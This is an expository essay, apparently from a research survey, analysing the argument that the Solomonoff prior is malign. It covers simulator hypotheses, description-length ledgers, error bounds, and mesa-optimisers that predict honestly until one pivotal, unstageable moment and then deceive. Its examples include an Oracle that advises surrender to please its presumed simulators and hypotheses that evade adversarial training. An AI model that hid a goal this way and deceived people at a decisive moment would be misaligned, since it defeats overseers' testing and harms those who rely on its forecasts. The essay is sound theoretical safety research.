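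Even if the rival civilisations' manipulations cancelled out, they would still distort the forecast. Suppose malign hypotheses hold 90% of the weight and split evenly between predicting a 0 and predicting a 1, while the remaining hypotheses assign a 99% probability to a 1. M then assigns a probability of about 55% to a 1. The person who relies on M loses nearly all the information in the forecast, even though the rival civilisations gain nothing overall.

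A different kind of cancellation could protect everyone. If people conclude that the prior is unsafe and refuse to use it, civilisations elsewhere may reason the same way. Nobody would then have a reason to manipulate the prior, because nobody would be using it. Xu points out that this fails if some civilisation doesn't notice the danger. One with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation to M as soon as anyone there thought of it.

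### Whether turning malign makes a program longer

A program that predicts correctly for a million steps and then deceives seems to need everything in a program that keeps predicting correctly, plus an instruction to switch at a particular step. If so, the deceptive program would be longer and would always have less weight.

This is true of programs that have the change written into them. The program that prints l zeros and then 1s, for example, has to include a description of l. But a malign hypothesis of the kind Christiano describes contains only some physical laws, a start state and a bridge rule. The inhabitants work out that they should predict correctly until an important decision comes, and the date of the switch follows from their calculations. As Xu puts it, the strategy is not hardcoded, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

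The same reasoning applies to the consequentialists' intelligence. A programmer who wrote a deceptive agent directly would need many bits to describe how it plans, but specifying a universe in which agents evolve doesn't require that description, just as the laws of physics don't include a description of brains.

The reply removes one reason to expect malign hypotheses to be longer, but it doesn't show that they are as short as the true one. The honest and malign programs contain different universes and different bridge rules, so either could be shorter. The inhabitants' freedom to choose can also make a deceptive civilisation harder to specify. If a civilisation in a given universe would choose to predict honestly forever, no small change to the program's text is guaranteed to make it deceive, so someone who wants a deceptive civilisation has to search for a different start state.

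### Reasoning about a prior that no program can compute

In August 2024, a critic raised a difficulty that earlier expositions had not dealt with. The consequentialists live inside a program, and no program can compute M, so they can't compute M's forecasts or fully simulate anyone who uses those forecasts. Yet in the argument, they search other universes for users of M.

The critic considered two ways to make sense of this. The users might live in universes whose physics permits uncomputable devices, but then the consequentialists can't simulate those universes. Or the users might live in computable universes and rely on some approximation to M. The consequentialists could simulate and reason about that approximation, but their output is only sure to affect M and might not affect the approximation.

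The need for speed widens this gap. A practical approximation has to answer in a reasonable time, so it will tend to favour fast programs. A program that forecasts one sensor's readings by running an entire universe is extremely slow. The users whom the consequentialists can simulate therefore probably use methods that give the consequentialists' program little or no weight.

Even if the approximation runs their program, the consequentialists face a loop. To see what a user does with their output, they have to simulate the user's universe. That universe contains the user's computer, which runs the consequentialists' universe, including this same simulation. Each copy runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the simulated user reads a particular bit, the event that determined it is far in the consequentialists' past, so they can no longer change it.

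The critic also doubted, more generally, that a program could steer the search it is part of. People search through many programs because they don't know which one to trust. If a single program understood the whole search well enough to steer it, they could have consulted that program and skipped the search. The malign-prior argument therefore requires that influencing a search takes much less power than carrying it out, and the critic had not seen anyone show this.

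Some respondents thought that such differences in power are common. One of ten experts advising a government can guess, without simulating the government, which signals the officials will trust. Or suppose several people each receive different measurements of a pyramid, and everyone knows which kinds the others have. A skilled participant can use geometry to work out who can calculate the volume, without modeling anyone's mind. Consequentialists might reason about users of M in a similarly general way and treat their own approximation as close enough.

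The critic answered that a tiny error can change a result completely. In fluid dynamics, for example, a calculation of how a wing and the air interact is badly wrong if it ignores the thin boundary layer of air around the wing. Here, each approximation to M contains simulated agents who use a cruder approximation, and nobody had shown that the errors stay small. A respondent pointed out that chess programs also model opponents who model them, and they play well even if they treat moves far ahead as random.

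A more formal proposal uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle gives a random one. This lets predictors and the agents inside their hypotheses reason about each other consistently. But if the agents try to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent answer may be noise, and if they try to do what it predicts, many answers may be consistent and the definition doesn't select one. A supporter of the proposal noted that narrowing 2^100 possible actions to two would still convey 99 bits. Nobody in the exchange offered a mathematical model of the whole situation.

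M's uncomputability may matter less for a user's first important decision than this exchange suggests. In the sealed-room example, the sensor data come from a world that M has not yet affected. If that world is otherwise computable, a program can reproduce the data exactly without computing anything about M. The consequentialists can then simulate what people would do after each possible forecast and choose the forecast they prefer. They can't calculate their program's weight, but they don't need it to carry out the plan. Once people have acted on a forecast, later data depend on M, and the critic's objection becomes more serious.

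The point about speed is harder to answer because it concerns predictors that people could build. Xu concedes that the argument may be irrelevant to the real world, since the prior is hard to compute. It would take a separate argument to establish whether something similar happens with priors that penalise slow programs.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, tries to make the argument without M. He imagines a highly intelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. During a dispute with an alien civilisation, humans ask it whether their president would later approve of going to war or of giving in to the aliens' demands. The Oracle reasons that important moments like this take little compute to simulate, so it is probably in one of many simulations. It also guesses that most simulators have values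 closer to the aliens' and would arrange for the president to approve of giving in. It therefore predicts that the president would approve of giving in, although by ordinary calculation the humans would have won the war and been glad they fought it.

The Oracle never simulates its simulators in detail, and they don't have to compute M. Each only needs to make general guesses about what the other would do, which avoids most of the 2024 objection. But the conclusion now depends on how the Oracle reasons about simulations, and a designer could build a predictor that reasons differently. A designer can't remove the malign programs from M without replacing it with some other prior, because M includes every program by definition.

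## Why a false hypothesis might outweigh the true one

The danger from malign programs in the mixture depends on how much weight they have, relative to the true hypothesis, when someone relies on a forecast. For deterministic programs that fit the same record, relative weight depends only on the difference between their lengths.

### A ledger of bits

The true hypothesis is a program that computes our universe and prints the readings of one sensor. It needs the laws of physics, a start state and a bridge rule for that sensor.

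Charlie Steiner tried to estimate these lengths in 2022. He initially thought M wasn't particularly malign, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. By his estimate, a person receives about 10^16 bits of sensory data in 80 years, but writing down the state of the Earth's electrons would take around 10^51 bits, so a program that described the Earth directly would be far longer than the data it had to predict. Simulating the whole universe from a simple start might take a few hundred bits, and describing the design of a simple computer might take a few thousand more. The program must then pick out one computer from all those with the same design, including the many versions that quantum events could have produced.

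The simulation hypothesis is a program that computes a different universe and reads an output channel that its inhabitants, the simulators, control. The program can be much shorter because it doesn't mention our universe or our sensor. However, the simulators can't send every predictor's data through one channel, so they have to choose whose data to print. If they choose at random and pick our predictor with probability 2^(−570), the hypothesis loses as much weight as it would if its program were 570 bits longer.

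The numbers in the ledger below are invented because nobody knows the real ones. The simulators are assumed to start with the probabilities that ordinary physical hypotheses would give to every possible source of data. They then discard the sources that no predictor relies on and share the probability among the rest.

| What the bits specify | True hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
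| The simulators' universe: laws and start state | – | 300 |
| The simulators' output channel | – | 50 |
| Our universe: laws and start state | 500 | 500 |
| A predictor's sensor, as opposed to any other physical event | 400 | 0 |
| This sensor, as opposed to another predictor's | 100 | 100 |
| Saving from serving only some predictors | – | −30 |
| Total | 1000 | 920 |

With these numbers, the simulation hypothesis is 80 bits shorter and has about 10^24 times as much weight. Our universe and the choice among predictors' sensors add the same number of bits to both columns, so those entries could be ten times larger without changing the result. The result depends on how the bits needed to single out predictors' sensors from everything else in a universe (400 here) compare with the bits needed to specify the simulators' universe and channel, minus the 30-bit saving (320 here). If singling out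 the sensors took 300 bits, the true hypothesis would be 20 bits shorter and have about a million times the weight.

This comparison also depends on the choice of universal machine. A machine with a short built-in code for "the sensor of a predictor" would remove most of the 400 bits. More data can't correct for this choice as long as the two hypotheses make the same predictions.

### Cartesian predictors

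In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy explains why the 400-bit entry might be so large. She imagines a being that wizards summon to save their world. It wakes with no memories but soon understands that world's physics far better than they do. It still can't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or a patch of sea. Then it works out that many simple universes probably contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one, and that they would do so from the summoned being's point of view because its decisions matter most. The being concludes that it is in such a simulation and sets out to serve the simulators.

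The being in the story is a Cartesian predictor, one that models its input as coming from outside and doesn't model itself as part of the world. Such a predictor needs more than the laws of physics to explain its data, because the data also depend on where in the universe they come from. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that, under M, the observations might as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. M has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Someone who builds a predictor knows that its data come from a sensor, but M needs hundreds of bits to express this. The simulators need almost no extra bits to specify the same fact, because they aren't interested in locations such as dust clouds and don't have to rule them out.

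According to Kosoy, a predictor faces this problem if it prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian and can reason well enough about possible simulators. Kosoy calls the study of such simulators metacosmology. It would cover which simple laws produce intelligent life, what such minds tend to want, what resources they have and therefore which simulations they might run. The predictor could estimate all this statistically without running any simulator's universe. Kosoy therefore disagrees with Xu's suggestion that the problem comes from M's strange notion of simplicity. Her argument is informal, and she says a proper analysis would need a theory of predictors whose hypotheses do not include the true world.

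Wyeth gives a reason to think the simulators' advantage is limited. If intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, a description of that universe also provides a short description of intelligence. A program that outputs our true sensor data could use this description too. It would run the simulators' universe to obtain examples of intelligence, then search our universe for something similar and read its sensor.

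In the ledger, this would replace the 400-bit entry with 300 bits for the simulators' universe plus the length of the comparison. If the comparison took 40 bits, the true hypothesis would have a length of 940 bits, only 20 bits longer than the false one. It would still have about a million times less weight, and nobody has shown how to write the comparison. Recognising the same kind of thing under different laws of physics could take far more than 40 bits. But the argument does mean that the simulators can have a large advantage only if intelligence is hard to recognise even with a universe full of examples.

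### Influence weighting

The last entry before the totals is a saving of 30 bits from influence weighting, the weight simulators gain by serving only the users and decisions they want to affect. Probabilities have to sum to one, so simulators who ignore most predictors can give more probability to the rest. If they serve one predictor in a million, each predictor they serve gets a million times the share it would otherwise have had.

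Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits a given group of simulators. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. Together, these guesses give a factor between 10^9 and 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits.

The two fractions can be multiplied only if the second is measured among the decisions left after applying the first. Suppose there are a billion equally likely decisions, of which a thousand use a suitable machine and a million are important. If the two properties are independent, about one decision has both, and the simulators can give it a billion times its original share. But if every decision made with a suitable machine is also important, a thousand decisions have both properties, and the simulators can give each only a million times its original share.

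The fractions also have to be shares of probability, which can differ from shares of the number of decisions. Important moments may be easier to describe than ordinary ones, so they can have a larger share of the probability. If one decision in a thousand is important but such decisions have a tenth of the probability, ignoring the rest gains a factor of only ten. Once a calculation has excluded all but the important decisions, including another factor of a thousand for importance would count the same advantage twice.

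Even if the multiplication is allowed, 40 bits is small compared with Xu's guess of 128 bits for a Game of Life universe and its output channel, or even with the 80 bits at the bottom of his range. On these figures, influence weighting alone wouldn't make a malign hypothesis shorter than the true one. Most of the saving would have to come from the bridge rule.

In an exchange that followed another review of Xu's post, Kosoy said that malign hypotheses would lose their enormous advantage over the true one under her theory, in which hypotheses need no bridge rules. A respondent agreed that this removes one advantage but thought that malign hypotheses would still benefit greatly from influence weighting. Xu's guesses support Kosoy's view, unless the simulators can ignore a far larger share of predictors than he assumed. Even ignoring all but one in a quadrillion would save only 50 bits.

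### A trillion copies

Wei Dai, replying to an earlier post by Wyeth, gave an accounting that doesn't need a simpler universe. Suppose the real world and the simulators' world have the same laws of physics and differ only in their start states. The simulators have colonised their universe and built a trillion full-scale physical copies of the real planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The two description lengths are then

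real planet: K(laws) + K(real start | laws) + K(pointer to the planet)

one copy: K(laws) + K(simulators' start | laws) + K(pointer to the copy).

The terms for the laws cancel, and Dai expects the other terms to be about equal, because the simulators' civilisation and its technology develop from the start state without any further description. Each copy would therefore have about the same weight as the real planet, and together the copies would have far more. This requires civilisations like the real one to become simulators fairly often, though with Dai's trillion copies, one in a thousand would be enough.

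A trillion copies don't always have a trillion times the weight of one, as Wyeth pointed out in the discussion. All the pointers into one universe share a total weight of at most 1. If pointing to an ordinary place takes 400 bits, a trillion copies in such places together have about as much weight as one copy in a place that takes 360 bits, since a trillion is about 2^40. A single copy in a place that takes 60 bits would have far more weight than all of them. The number of copies matters when they are as hard to locate as the original, but simulators who know how M works would do better to put one copy somewhere easy to describe.

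Dai's simulators could also keep their weight as time passes. After interfering with a copy, they could stop it and use the resources to run a new one that matches the real planet's history so far. If the people on the real planet trust M, they should then expect departures from their known physics at any moment.

Wyeth replies that the hypothesis also has to specify when the interference happens. Simulators would choose pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and few moments can have these. For example, fewer than 2,048 moments can have descriptions of 10 bits or less. Such moments become rarer over time, so a predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But description lengths grow very slowly, so the possibility of interference could affect the predictor's forecasts for many years, especially around important events.

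Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument because he thought M handled evidence properly. He reasoned that if M gave significant weight to a simulation hypothesis, people should too, and that calling this an attack made no sense. He changed his mind in April 2025 after talking to other researchers at a conference. He was persuaded because M does not predict that it is running on a computer, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it.

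Wyeth still thinks the argument depends on many conditions. Besides simple physics, early life, plenty of computing power and simulators who care about other universes, it requires intelligence to evolve without being written into the program. A program that included a description of intelligence could use it to find the predictor directly, without simulators. The predictor's universe must also be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor must be able to reason about the simulators, at least approximately. Wyeth has no proof that any of these conditions fails, but because there are so many, he guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice.

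### The argument without Solomonoff induction

Matolcsi's Oracle, which advised humans to give in to an alien civilisation, relies on an idea from Bostrom (2003) rather than on comparing the lengths of programs. Bostrom argued that if most minds like ours are simulated, we should think we are probably simulated too.

Matolcsi considers the Oracle's reasoning, which is his version of the argument, the same as the argument about M. In his version, the simulations outnumber the real world, whereas in the version with M the simulators may run only one simulation, but in a place with a very short description. He prefers his version because it avoids questions such as whether life can evolve in a very simple universe. The simulators' universe can be much like ours if they run enough simulations.

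He blames the Oracle's bad advice on two mistakes. The first is that the Oracle and the humans have different reasons to think they are simulated. In the story, a farmer whose planet has gone to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle, so the world is probably real. The Oracle agrees this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it thinks only its own observations are simulated. Similarly, the milkmaid in Kosoy's story would have little reason to believe in simulators who care about the summoned being.

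The humans' second mistake, which Matolcsi thinks is the larger one, was asking for a probability. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the decision is happening in a simulation, but a real decision affects a million times as much. The real case then accounts for 1,000 units of expected importance and the simulated case for about 1, so the humans should choose as if the world were real. Similarly, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that, after finishing his post, he would see a message of thanks in the sky just before his simulation ended, but he would not have bet $100 on it, because money is worth almost nothing in a simulation that is about to end.

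A comment on Matolcsi's post objects that simulators are no more likely to want one thing than its opposite, so their possible existence shouldn't affect a decision. Matolcsi replies that nearly all simulators would want us to give power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves them. This answers the claim that their wishes cancel completely, but it doesn't show that an Oracle could work out which side the simulators would take in a border dispute. Matolcsi admits he has low confidence in that part of his story.

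### Steiner's case that it isn't serious

Steiner's calculations changed his mind about the prior but didn't make him worry about it. He found that the result depends mainly on how unusual it is to use M. Simulators have to pick out our universe and then one user within it, whereas the true hypothesis has to pick out one computer among all similar computers. If only one computer in a billion uses M, the simulators save about 30 bits. If all of them do, the simulators save nothing and the true hypothesis is probably safe. The most exposed person would be the first in a universe to find a working Solomonoff predictor and use it for a crucial decision, because the simulators could pick out that person with very few bits.

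Steiner also thinks that repeated use wouldn't protect anyone whose forecasts the simulators already control. The simulators can't compute M's answers, so they have to guess them, which carries a penalty of one bit for every bit of output. The same penalty applies to every other program, since M's answers are effectively random for all of them.

He concludes that someone with a Solomonoff predictor shouldn't trust it for an important decision, but he regards this as a curiosity because nobody has one. Practical methods ignore hypotheses they can't run, and he doubts that they could predict the simulators' wishes by abstract reasoning. A simple universe can contain creatures with complicated desires, as ours does. Even if someone knew what the simulators wanted, it would be hard to know which string of bits would bring it about. He allows a few exceptions. If a universe-destroying bomb were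 set to go off when the predictor printed a 1, most simulators would probably avoid printing a 1.

Kosoy and Steiner therefore disagree about how much a predictor could learn about simulators without running them. Kosoy expects a sufficiently intelligent predictor to estimate their general aims, while Steiner thinks nearly everything relevant depends on details that only a full simulation would reveal. Neither gives a calculation. The bomb case shows that abstract reasoning can sometimes be enough, but few real decisions have consequences that almost every possible civilisation would judge the same way.

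### A mistake or a correct inference?

If M gives most of the weight to a hypothesis that we are in a simulation, one response is to believe that hypothesis. One commenter on Xu's post thought the argument was less about a malign prior than about a malign reality, and recommended building agents that can cope with being simulated. Another said that if simulators pay special attention to our universe because it contains life, this is evidence that we are simulated.

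Wyeth compares the argument to one for intelligent design: you could have been a rock, so you were unlikely to be a thinking being, and perhaps a thinking being made the universe and cares about you. Someone who already knows that only thinking beings ask such questions shouldn't be surprised to be one. M isn't conditioned on the corresponding fact about itself, so to that extent the high probability it assigns to a simulation is a mistake.

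We would have to take other evidence seriously. Kosoy suggests that metacosmology might one day explain the exact value of a physical constant, when nothing else does, as the value that simulators like to simulate. Nobody has found such evidence, but if someone did, everyone in the universe could examine it, including the farmer and the milkmaid, and it wouldn't depend on the bridge rule.

The claim that simulated observers are more common than real ones falls between these cases. In a finite world, we could settle it by counting them. An infinite world may contain infinitely many of both, so comparing them requires a rule for weighting each observer. M provides one such rule, which gives more weight to moments with shorter descriptions. Matolcsi finds this very odd. A friend of his who accepts the rule remarked that when humanity made the hottest object in the known universe, it must have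 been very good for our souls, because it made our experiences easier to describe. In the comments, Matolcsi says there may be an objective fact about how much each observer counts. A critic replies that the choice of weights is partly arbitrary, like a choice of ethical principles. If the critic is right, the probability M assigns to being simulated can't be simply correct or incorrect, because it depends partly on a choice that no observation could test.

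A forecast can be right for most copies of an Oracle and still harm people who rely on it. Suppose an Oracle has a thousand copies with identical records, and 999 of them are in simulations whose owners will make the president approve of surrender. A forecast of approval will be right for those 999, but the remaining copy will give the same forecast to people who could have won a real war.

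## Why good average prediction does not exclude one catastrophic failure

Solomonoff's theorem seems to refute the malign-prior argument, an objection that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised in a review of Xu's post. In any computable world, M eventually predicts as well as the best program for that world, so consequentialists who print anything other than the best prediction lose weight to a program that prints it. Wentworth concludes that in the long run these agents can't steer forecasts, because they lose their influence by using it. Concentrating on users whose universal machine gives the consequentialists' universe a short description doesn't help, since that only raises the consequentialists' starting weight. Wentworth proposes giving M enough data before relying on its predictions, but adds that nobody can know how much is enough, because the bound contains an uncomputable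 constant.

Christiano replied that malign behaviour requires only that some important decisions bring no feedback on whether the forecast was right, and that the agents inside the prior can recognise those decisions. The agents can then keep their weight by predicting honestly everywhere else. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

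### A lead of 30 bits

A small example shows how Christiano's reply can be consistent with the theorem. Suppose the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and a malign one is 970, perhaps because of the savings on bridge rules described in the previous section. Both are deterministic, and they print the same bits until step T. At step T, the crew of a colony's only ship wants to know whether a storm is coming. The malign hypothesis prints 0, for calm weather, but there is a storm.

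Before step T, the malign hypothesis has 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight of the true one. More data from before T wouldn't change this, because both programs predict that data correctly. M therefore gives the storm a probability of about 2^(−30) and incurs a log loss of about 30 bits when it arrives. The storm refutes the malign program, so M's predictions then follow the true one, and its weather forecasts are excellent from then on.

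Wentworth's claim about the long run is correct here, even though the ship sank. The malign hypothesis spoiled one forecast and then lost all its weight. A predictor can fail this way any finite number of times and still converge, which is Sterkenburg's test for a universally reliable predictor.

The theorem would allow more than one sinking. M's total log loss can be as high as 1,000 bits, which is enough for 33 failures of 30 bits each, at any steps. If M were less confident each time, it could fail more often. The limit is about 100 failures if M assigns the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 failures if it assigns a probability of 1/2.

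Reaching 33 failures would take an unlikely set of hypotheses. After each failure, the next malign hypothesis needs a 30-bit lead over everything that remains, so the lengths would have to be 10, 40, 70 and so on up to 970 bits. A 10-bit program can't match a detailed weather record for long. The bits that M has already lost also count against its allowance. If the two programs in the example hold nearly all the weight consistent with the record, M has lost about 970 bits by step T, and the remaining 30 allow exactly one more failure of this size.

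A similar point came up in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a method for learning to imitate a human demonstrator. One commenter guessed that the correct model of the human has a prior probability below 2^(−10^14), which would make any guarantee useless if its bound grew in proportion to the inverse of that probability. One author replied that ordinary observations would rule out most competing models. If the first observation were a particular paragraph of English, at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would presumably have predicted something else. Once only models capable of predicting correctly remain, the relevant quantity is the ratio of the true model's weight to the weight of the treacherous models. In the storm example, that ratio is 2^(−30) rather than 2^(−1000).

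Users can't work out how much more loss the bound allows. Even if they could run M and add up its losses, they would need to know K(μ), the length of the hypothesis they are trying to find. If M has lost 970 bits so far, the true hypothesis might be 970 bits long, in which case M has finished making mistakes, or it might be 1,000 bits long, in which case M could lose another 30.

### Failures on different dates

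The single malign hypothesis in the example could be replaced with a thousand, each with a thousandth of its weight and each making one false prediction on a different date. On the first date, the other 999 predict correctly, so M gives the false outcome a probability of only 0.1%. Each failure removes one hypothesis and raises the shares of the rest. M still gives the true outcome the higher probability until two malign hypotheses remain, when it gives the two outcomes about equal probability. On the last date, the one remaining malign hypothesis has about a million times the weight of the true hypothesis, so M gives the false outcome a probability close to 1.

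M loses about 10 bits over the first 999 dates combined and about 20 bits on the last, so the total is 30 bits, as before. Dividing the malign weight among many dates therefore protects users on nearly all of them. The danger is greatest when hypotheses holding most of the malign weight deviate on the same forecast, which could happen without communication if one decision is obviously the most important.

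The same arithmetic applies to Dai's simulators, who replace each copy of a planet after interfering with it. Replacements let the interference continue for longer, but each copy has a fixed prior weight and loses it at its first false prediction. These weights have a finite sum, so the total weight of the copies that haven't yet made a false prediction must eventually fall below that of the true hypothesis.

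A predictor that follows only its highest-weighted hypothesis can make many more errors than one that averages over all of them. Suppose the thousand malign hypotheses have slightly different weights and deviate in order, heaviest first. The predictor is following each one when it deviates, so it is wrong a thousand times, whereas M was confidently wrong once. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gives the general comparison. The error bound for a full Bayesian mixture grows with the logarithm of one divided by the true hypothesis's prior weight, but for a predictor that uses one hypothesis at a time it grows with one divided by that weight. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−1000), the first bound is 1,000 bits and the second is of the order of 2^1000 errors.

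### The cost of a failure

The theorem limits how many bits M loses, but how much each failure harms the people who rely on M depends on the world. Suppose first that they can repair the damage from any wrong forecast within 100 steps, so that they lose at most 100 steps' worth of reward each time. If they always act on the outcome that M favours, they can be wrong at most 1,000 times, since M loses at least one bit each time. In total, they lose at most 100,000 steps' worth of reward, which is 10% of the reward available in a million steps but only 0.01% of the reward available in a billion.

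In a recoverable environment, users can treat the harm from malign hypotheses as limited, and Wentworth's remedy works. Users let M make its mistakes, repair the damage and eventually have a reliable predictor. They don't need to know when the failures will come or which hypotheses are malign.

In a world with traps, the same 30-bit failure can eliminate all later reward. If M's forecast at step 10,000 leads its users to choose the wrong door, they lose 99% of the reward they could have had in a million steps. M still predicts well after that, because it forecasts their lack of reward almost perfectly. Over a longer period, the percentage lost is even higher.

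Lowering the bound from 1,000 bits to 30 wouldn't help much either, because the ship could still sink. In a deterministic world, users can be sure that M doesn't favour the false outcome only if its remaining allowance is less than one bit. But the true hypothesis then already has more than half of the weight, which is what users hoped the theorem would give them.

Solomonoff's theorem holds in both worlds, and M might make the same forecasts in both. The theorem's limit on total error is a useful measure of safety only if the world is ergodic in Leike's sense.

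### What "out of distribution" means for one sequence

In machine learning, a system fails "out of distribution" if it goes wrong on inputs unlike its training data. The phrase suggests that one distribution produced the training data and another produces later inputs. M receives a single sequence, so it has no separate training distribution. Every step is also new in some respect, if only because no earlier step had the same position in the sequence.

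A useful definition of "out of distribution" therefore has to refer to the hypotheses. An input is out of distribution for a hypothesis if it is the first of a kind that the hypothesis treats differently. For the program that prints a million zeros and then 1s, step 1,000,001 is the first input of a new kind. For a malign hypothesis, the new kind might be a forecast on which someone is about to risk something irreplaceable.

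Such an input may look ordinary. M might have forecast the same coastline's weather for ten years before the colony's ship was ready to sail. The readings on the morning of the voyage would resemble thousands of earlier ones, so a tester comparing temperatures and pressures would find nothing unusual. The consequentialists know that this morning is different because they have simulated the colony as well as the weather.

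Independent samples would offer some protection. If 1% of all forecasts were of the dangerous kind, fewer than one in 20,000 tests of 1,000 independently chosen forecasts would miss that kind. But in a single sequence, a kind of input can be absent from a record of any length and then appear. Even in a statistically ergodic process, its first appearance could lead into a trap, and later appearances would come too late to help.

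### Missing and late feedback

Wentworth accepted that Christiano's emphasis on feedback was closer to the central issue than his own explanation had been. But unlike Christiano, he used "feedback" to mean information about which decision is correct. If trainers have this information for every class of decisions that an agent in the hypothesis space can recognise, they can build a dataset covering those classes and train M on it before using any of its forecasts. Agents that would have deviated then lose their weight during training. On this view, feedback doesn't need to continue during use, and catastrophes have no special role in the argument.

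Christiano answered that the trainers need to find the inputs on which the agents would deviate, as well as know the right decision. They could look for those inputs in advance by trying to make the system misbehave, which is called adversarial training. Or they could wait for the inputs to turn up in use and correct the errors afterwards, but that works only if none of the errors is catastrophic. If they can do neither, the first input that triggers the bad behaviour could kill them, even if they know the right answer to every question.

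Christiano's answer seems right for the agents described in the malign-prior argument. If they simulate our world accurately, they can wait for an event that nobody can stage in advance, such as the real news from a particular day next year. Trainers could write a fake news report, but agents who know the true history would recognise the fake. Wentworth's remedy would still work against a hypothesis whose trigger is easy to reproduce, such as any request to transfer a large sum of money.

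Feedback may also arrive after people have acted. In the sealed-room example, users act today on a forecast of what a person will conclude after a year of thought. If the forecast is false, M loses 30 bits a year later, when the users may already have done something they can't undo. If they cancel the year of thought because they already have the forecast, the correction never arrives, so the malign hypothesis keeps all its weight and can mislead them again on the next question.

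The delay is worse when many decisions happen at once. Solomonoff's theorem assumes that M has been given all the earlier outcomes before it makes each forecast. Suppose 10,000 ships use the same predictor on the same morning, and it gives each of them a probability of 2^(−30) for the storm. If the storm comes, the forecasts lose about 300,000 bits in total, 300 times the maximum for forecasts made in sequence. This doesn't violate the theorem, because M made all the forecasts without any of the outcomes. If it had been given the first ship's outcome before making the second forecast, it would have lost almost nothing on the other 9,999. Christiano considers a first wave of simultaneous failures more realistic than a single fatal failure.

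### False answers about options that nobody takes

Every failure described so far has involved a false prediction about something that happened. M can also be wrong about options that its users reject, such as the slot machine that an agent never plays, and these errors do not increase its log loss.

Suppose users repeatedly choose between options A and B, and M forecasts the reward from each before they choose. Option A would yield 100 units and option B would yield 60. The true hypothesis predicts both correctly, while a malign hypothesis with a 30-bit lead predicts 0 for A and 60 for B. M's forecast for A is therefore about a ten-millionth of a unit, so the users choose B. They receive 60 units, and because both hypotheses predicted this, the weights don't change.

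The users lose 40 units every time they choose, and nothing limits how often this can happen.

If the users tried option A once, M would incur 30 bits of loss and the malign hypothesis would lose its weight. But the malign hypothesis could predict disaster for A instead of a reward of 0, and M's forecasts would then give the users a strong reason not to try it. AIXI's dogmatic prior has the same effect, except that here consequentialists can choose which options to predict disaster for.

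Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about whether experience would correct such beliefs. One argued that no number of observations could, because a good simulation is indistinguishable from the real world, so both hypotheses predict the same things. Another replied that the agent starts learning as soon as the predictions differ, for example when simulators fail to deliver a reward they were supposed to give. The second commenter added that threats may stay credible longer than promises, since the punishment might only follow an action the agent never takes.

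The first participant answered that an agent might also discover too late that a promise was false. It might expect a large reward for building a copy of the simulators' agent and handing over all its power. When the reward doesn't arrive, the agent learns that its belief was false but no longer has the power to act on that. Like the storm forecast, a false promise adds some bits to M's loss when the truth appears, whereas a threat that nobody tests can keep working indefinitely.

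### The exchange of April 2025 on error bounds

Another discussion in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* was about whether error bounds rule out mesa-optimisers. One participant started it by proposing a computable replacement for M that gives equal weight to every program that is N bits long, for some fixed N, and runs within a fixed time. Simpler programs still get more weight, because a program that needs only K bits can have any N − K bits after it and so appears in the list 2^(N−K) times. The proposer pointed out that this method has nearly the same guarantee as M. Its total prediction error exceeds that of any predictor in its class by at most that predictor's description length in bits.

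A critic objected that the time limit would normally exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. The surviving programs would be whatever a brute-force search had found to work and would not correspond to scientific theories. They might include a second, more efficient method of induction with its own prior.

The proposer was happy with that. The aim was a computable predictor that works well, and most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that are easy to compute. The proposer also did not expect a general induction method to dominate, because a program that finds a predictor and then runs it will almost never be the shortest way to write that predictor. The opposing view was that a moderately complex world could easily take longer to describe than many induction methods.

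The proposer's opponent then asked how anyone would know that the surviving programs generalise well and have no goals of their own. The proposer cited the error bounds. The opponent understood these to be asymptotic or average-case results and thought them useless here, because a mesa-optimiser could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction that served its goal, or could make false predictions about options that people were unlikely to choose. The opponent offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why error bounds rule out mesa-optimisers.

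The proposer replied that the bound covers the total expected error over every data point the predictor will ever see, but admitted that it wouldn't hold on real hardware if programs could interfere with the machine that runs them. The opponent, who already knew of a very similar bound, said that mesa-optimisers also predict very well on average, so they stay well below the limit. The opponent added that they can time their few false predictions carefully if they want to survive.

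The proposer described the bound correctly. It applies after any number of steps, and it excludes some kinds of mesa-optimiser. For example, if the true predictor takes 1,000 bits, no mesa-optimiser can cause 100 separate failures of 30 bits each on observed data. But the opponent's argument requires only one failure, which the bound allows. The proposer's answer would be enough if the environment were recoverable and the damage appeared in the data. Neither participant mentioned that condition, and most of their disagreement seems to depend on it.

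### When the world depends on the forecast

A second argument in Wentworth's review concerns cases where the guarantee fails. The theorem assumes a computable world, which excludes many worlds that react to M's forecasts or contain another copy of M. One of his examples is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

For example, a sound bank might fail tomorrow only if M gives its failure a probability above one half, because the depositors would then withdraw their money. If a malign hypothesis with a 30-bit lead predicts failure, the depositors see M's forecast and withdraw, and the bank fails. The malign hypothesis has caused the failure without losing any weight, since its prediction came true. The outcome instead refutes the hypothesis that the bank would survive, which would have been correct if M had favoured it.

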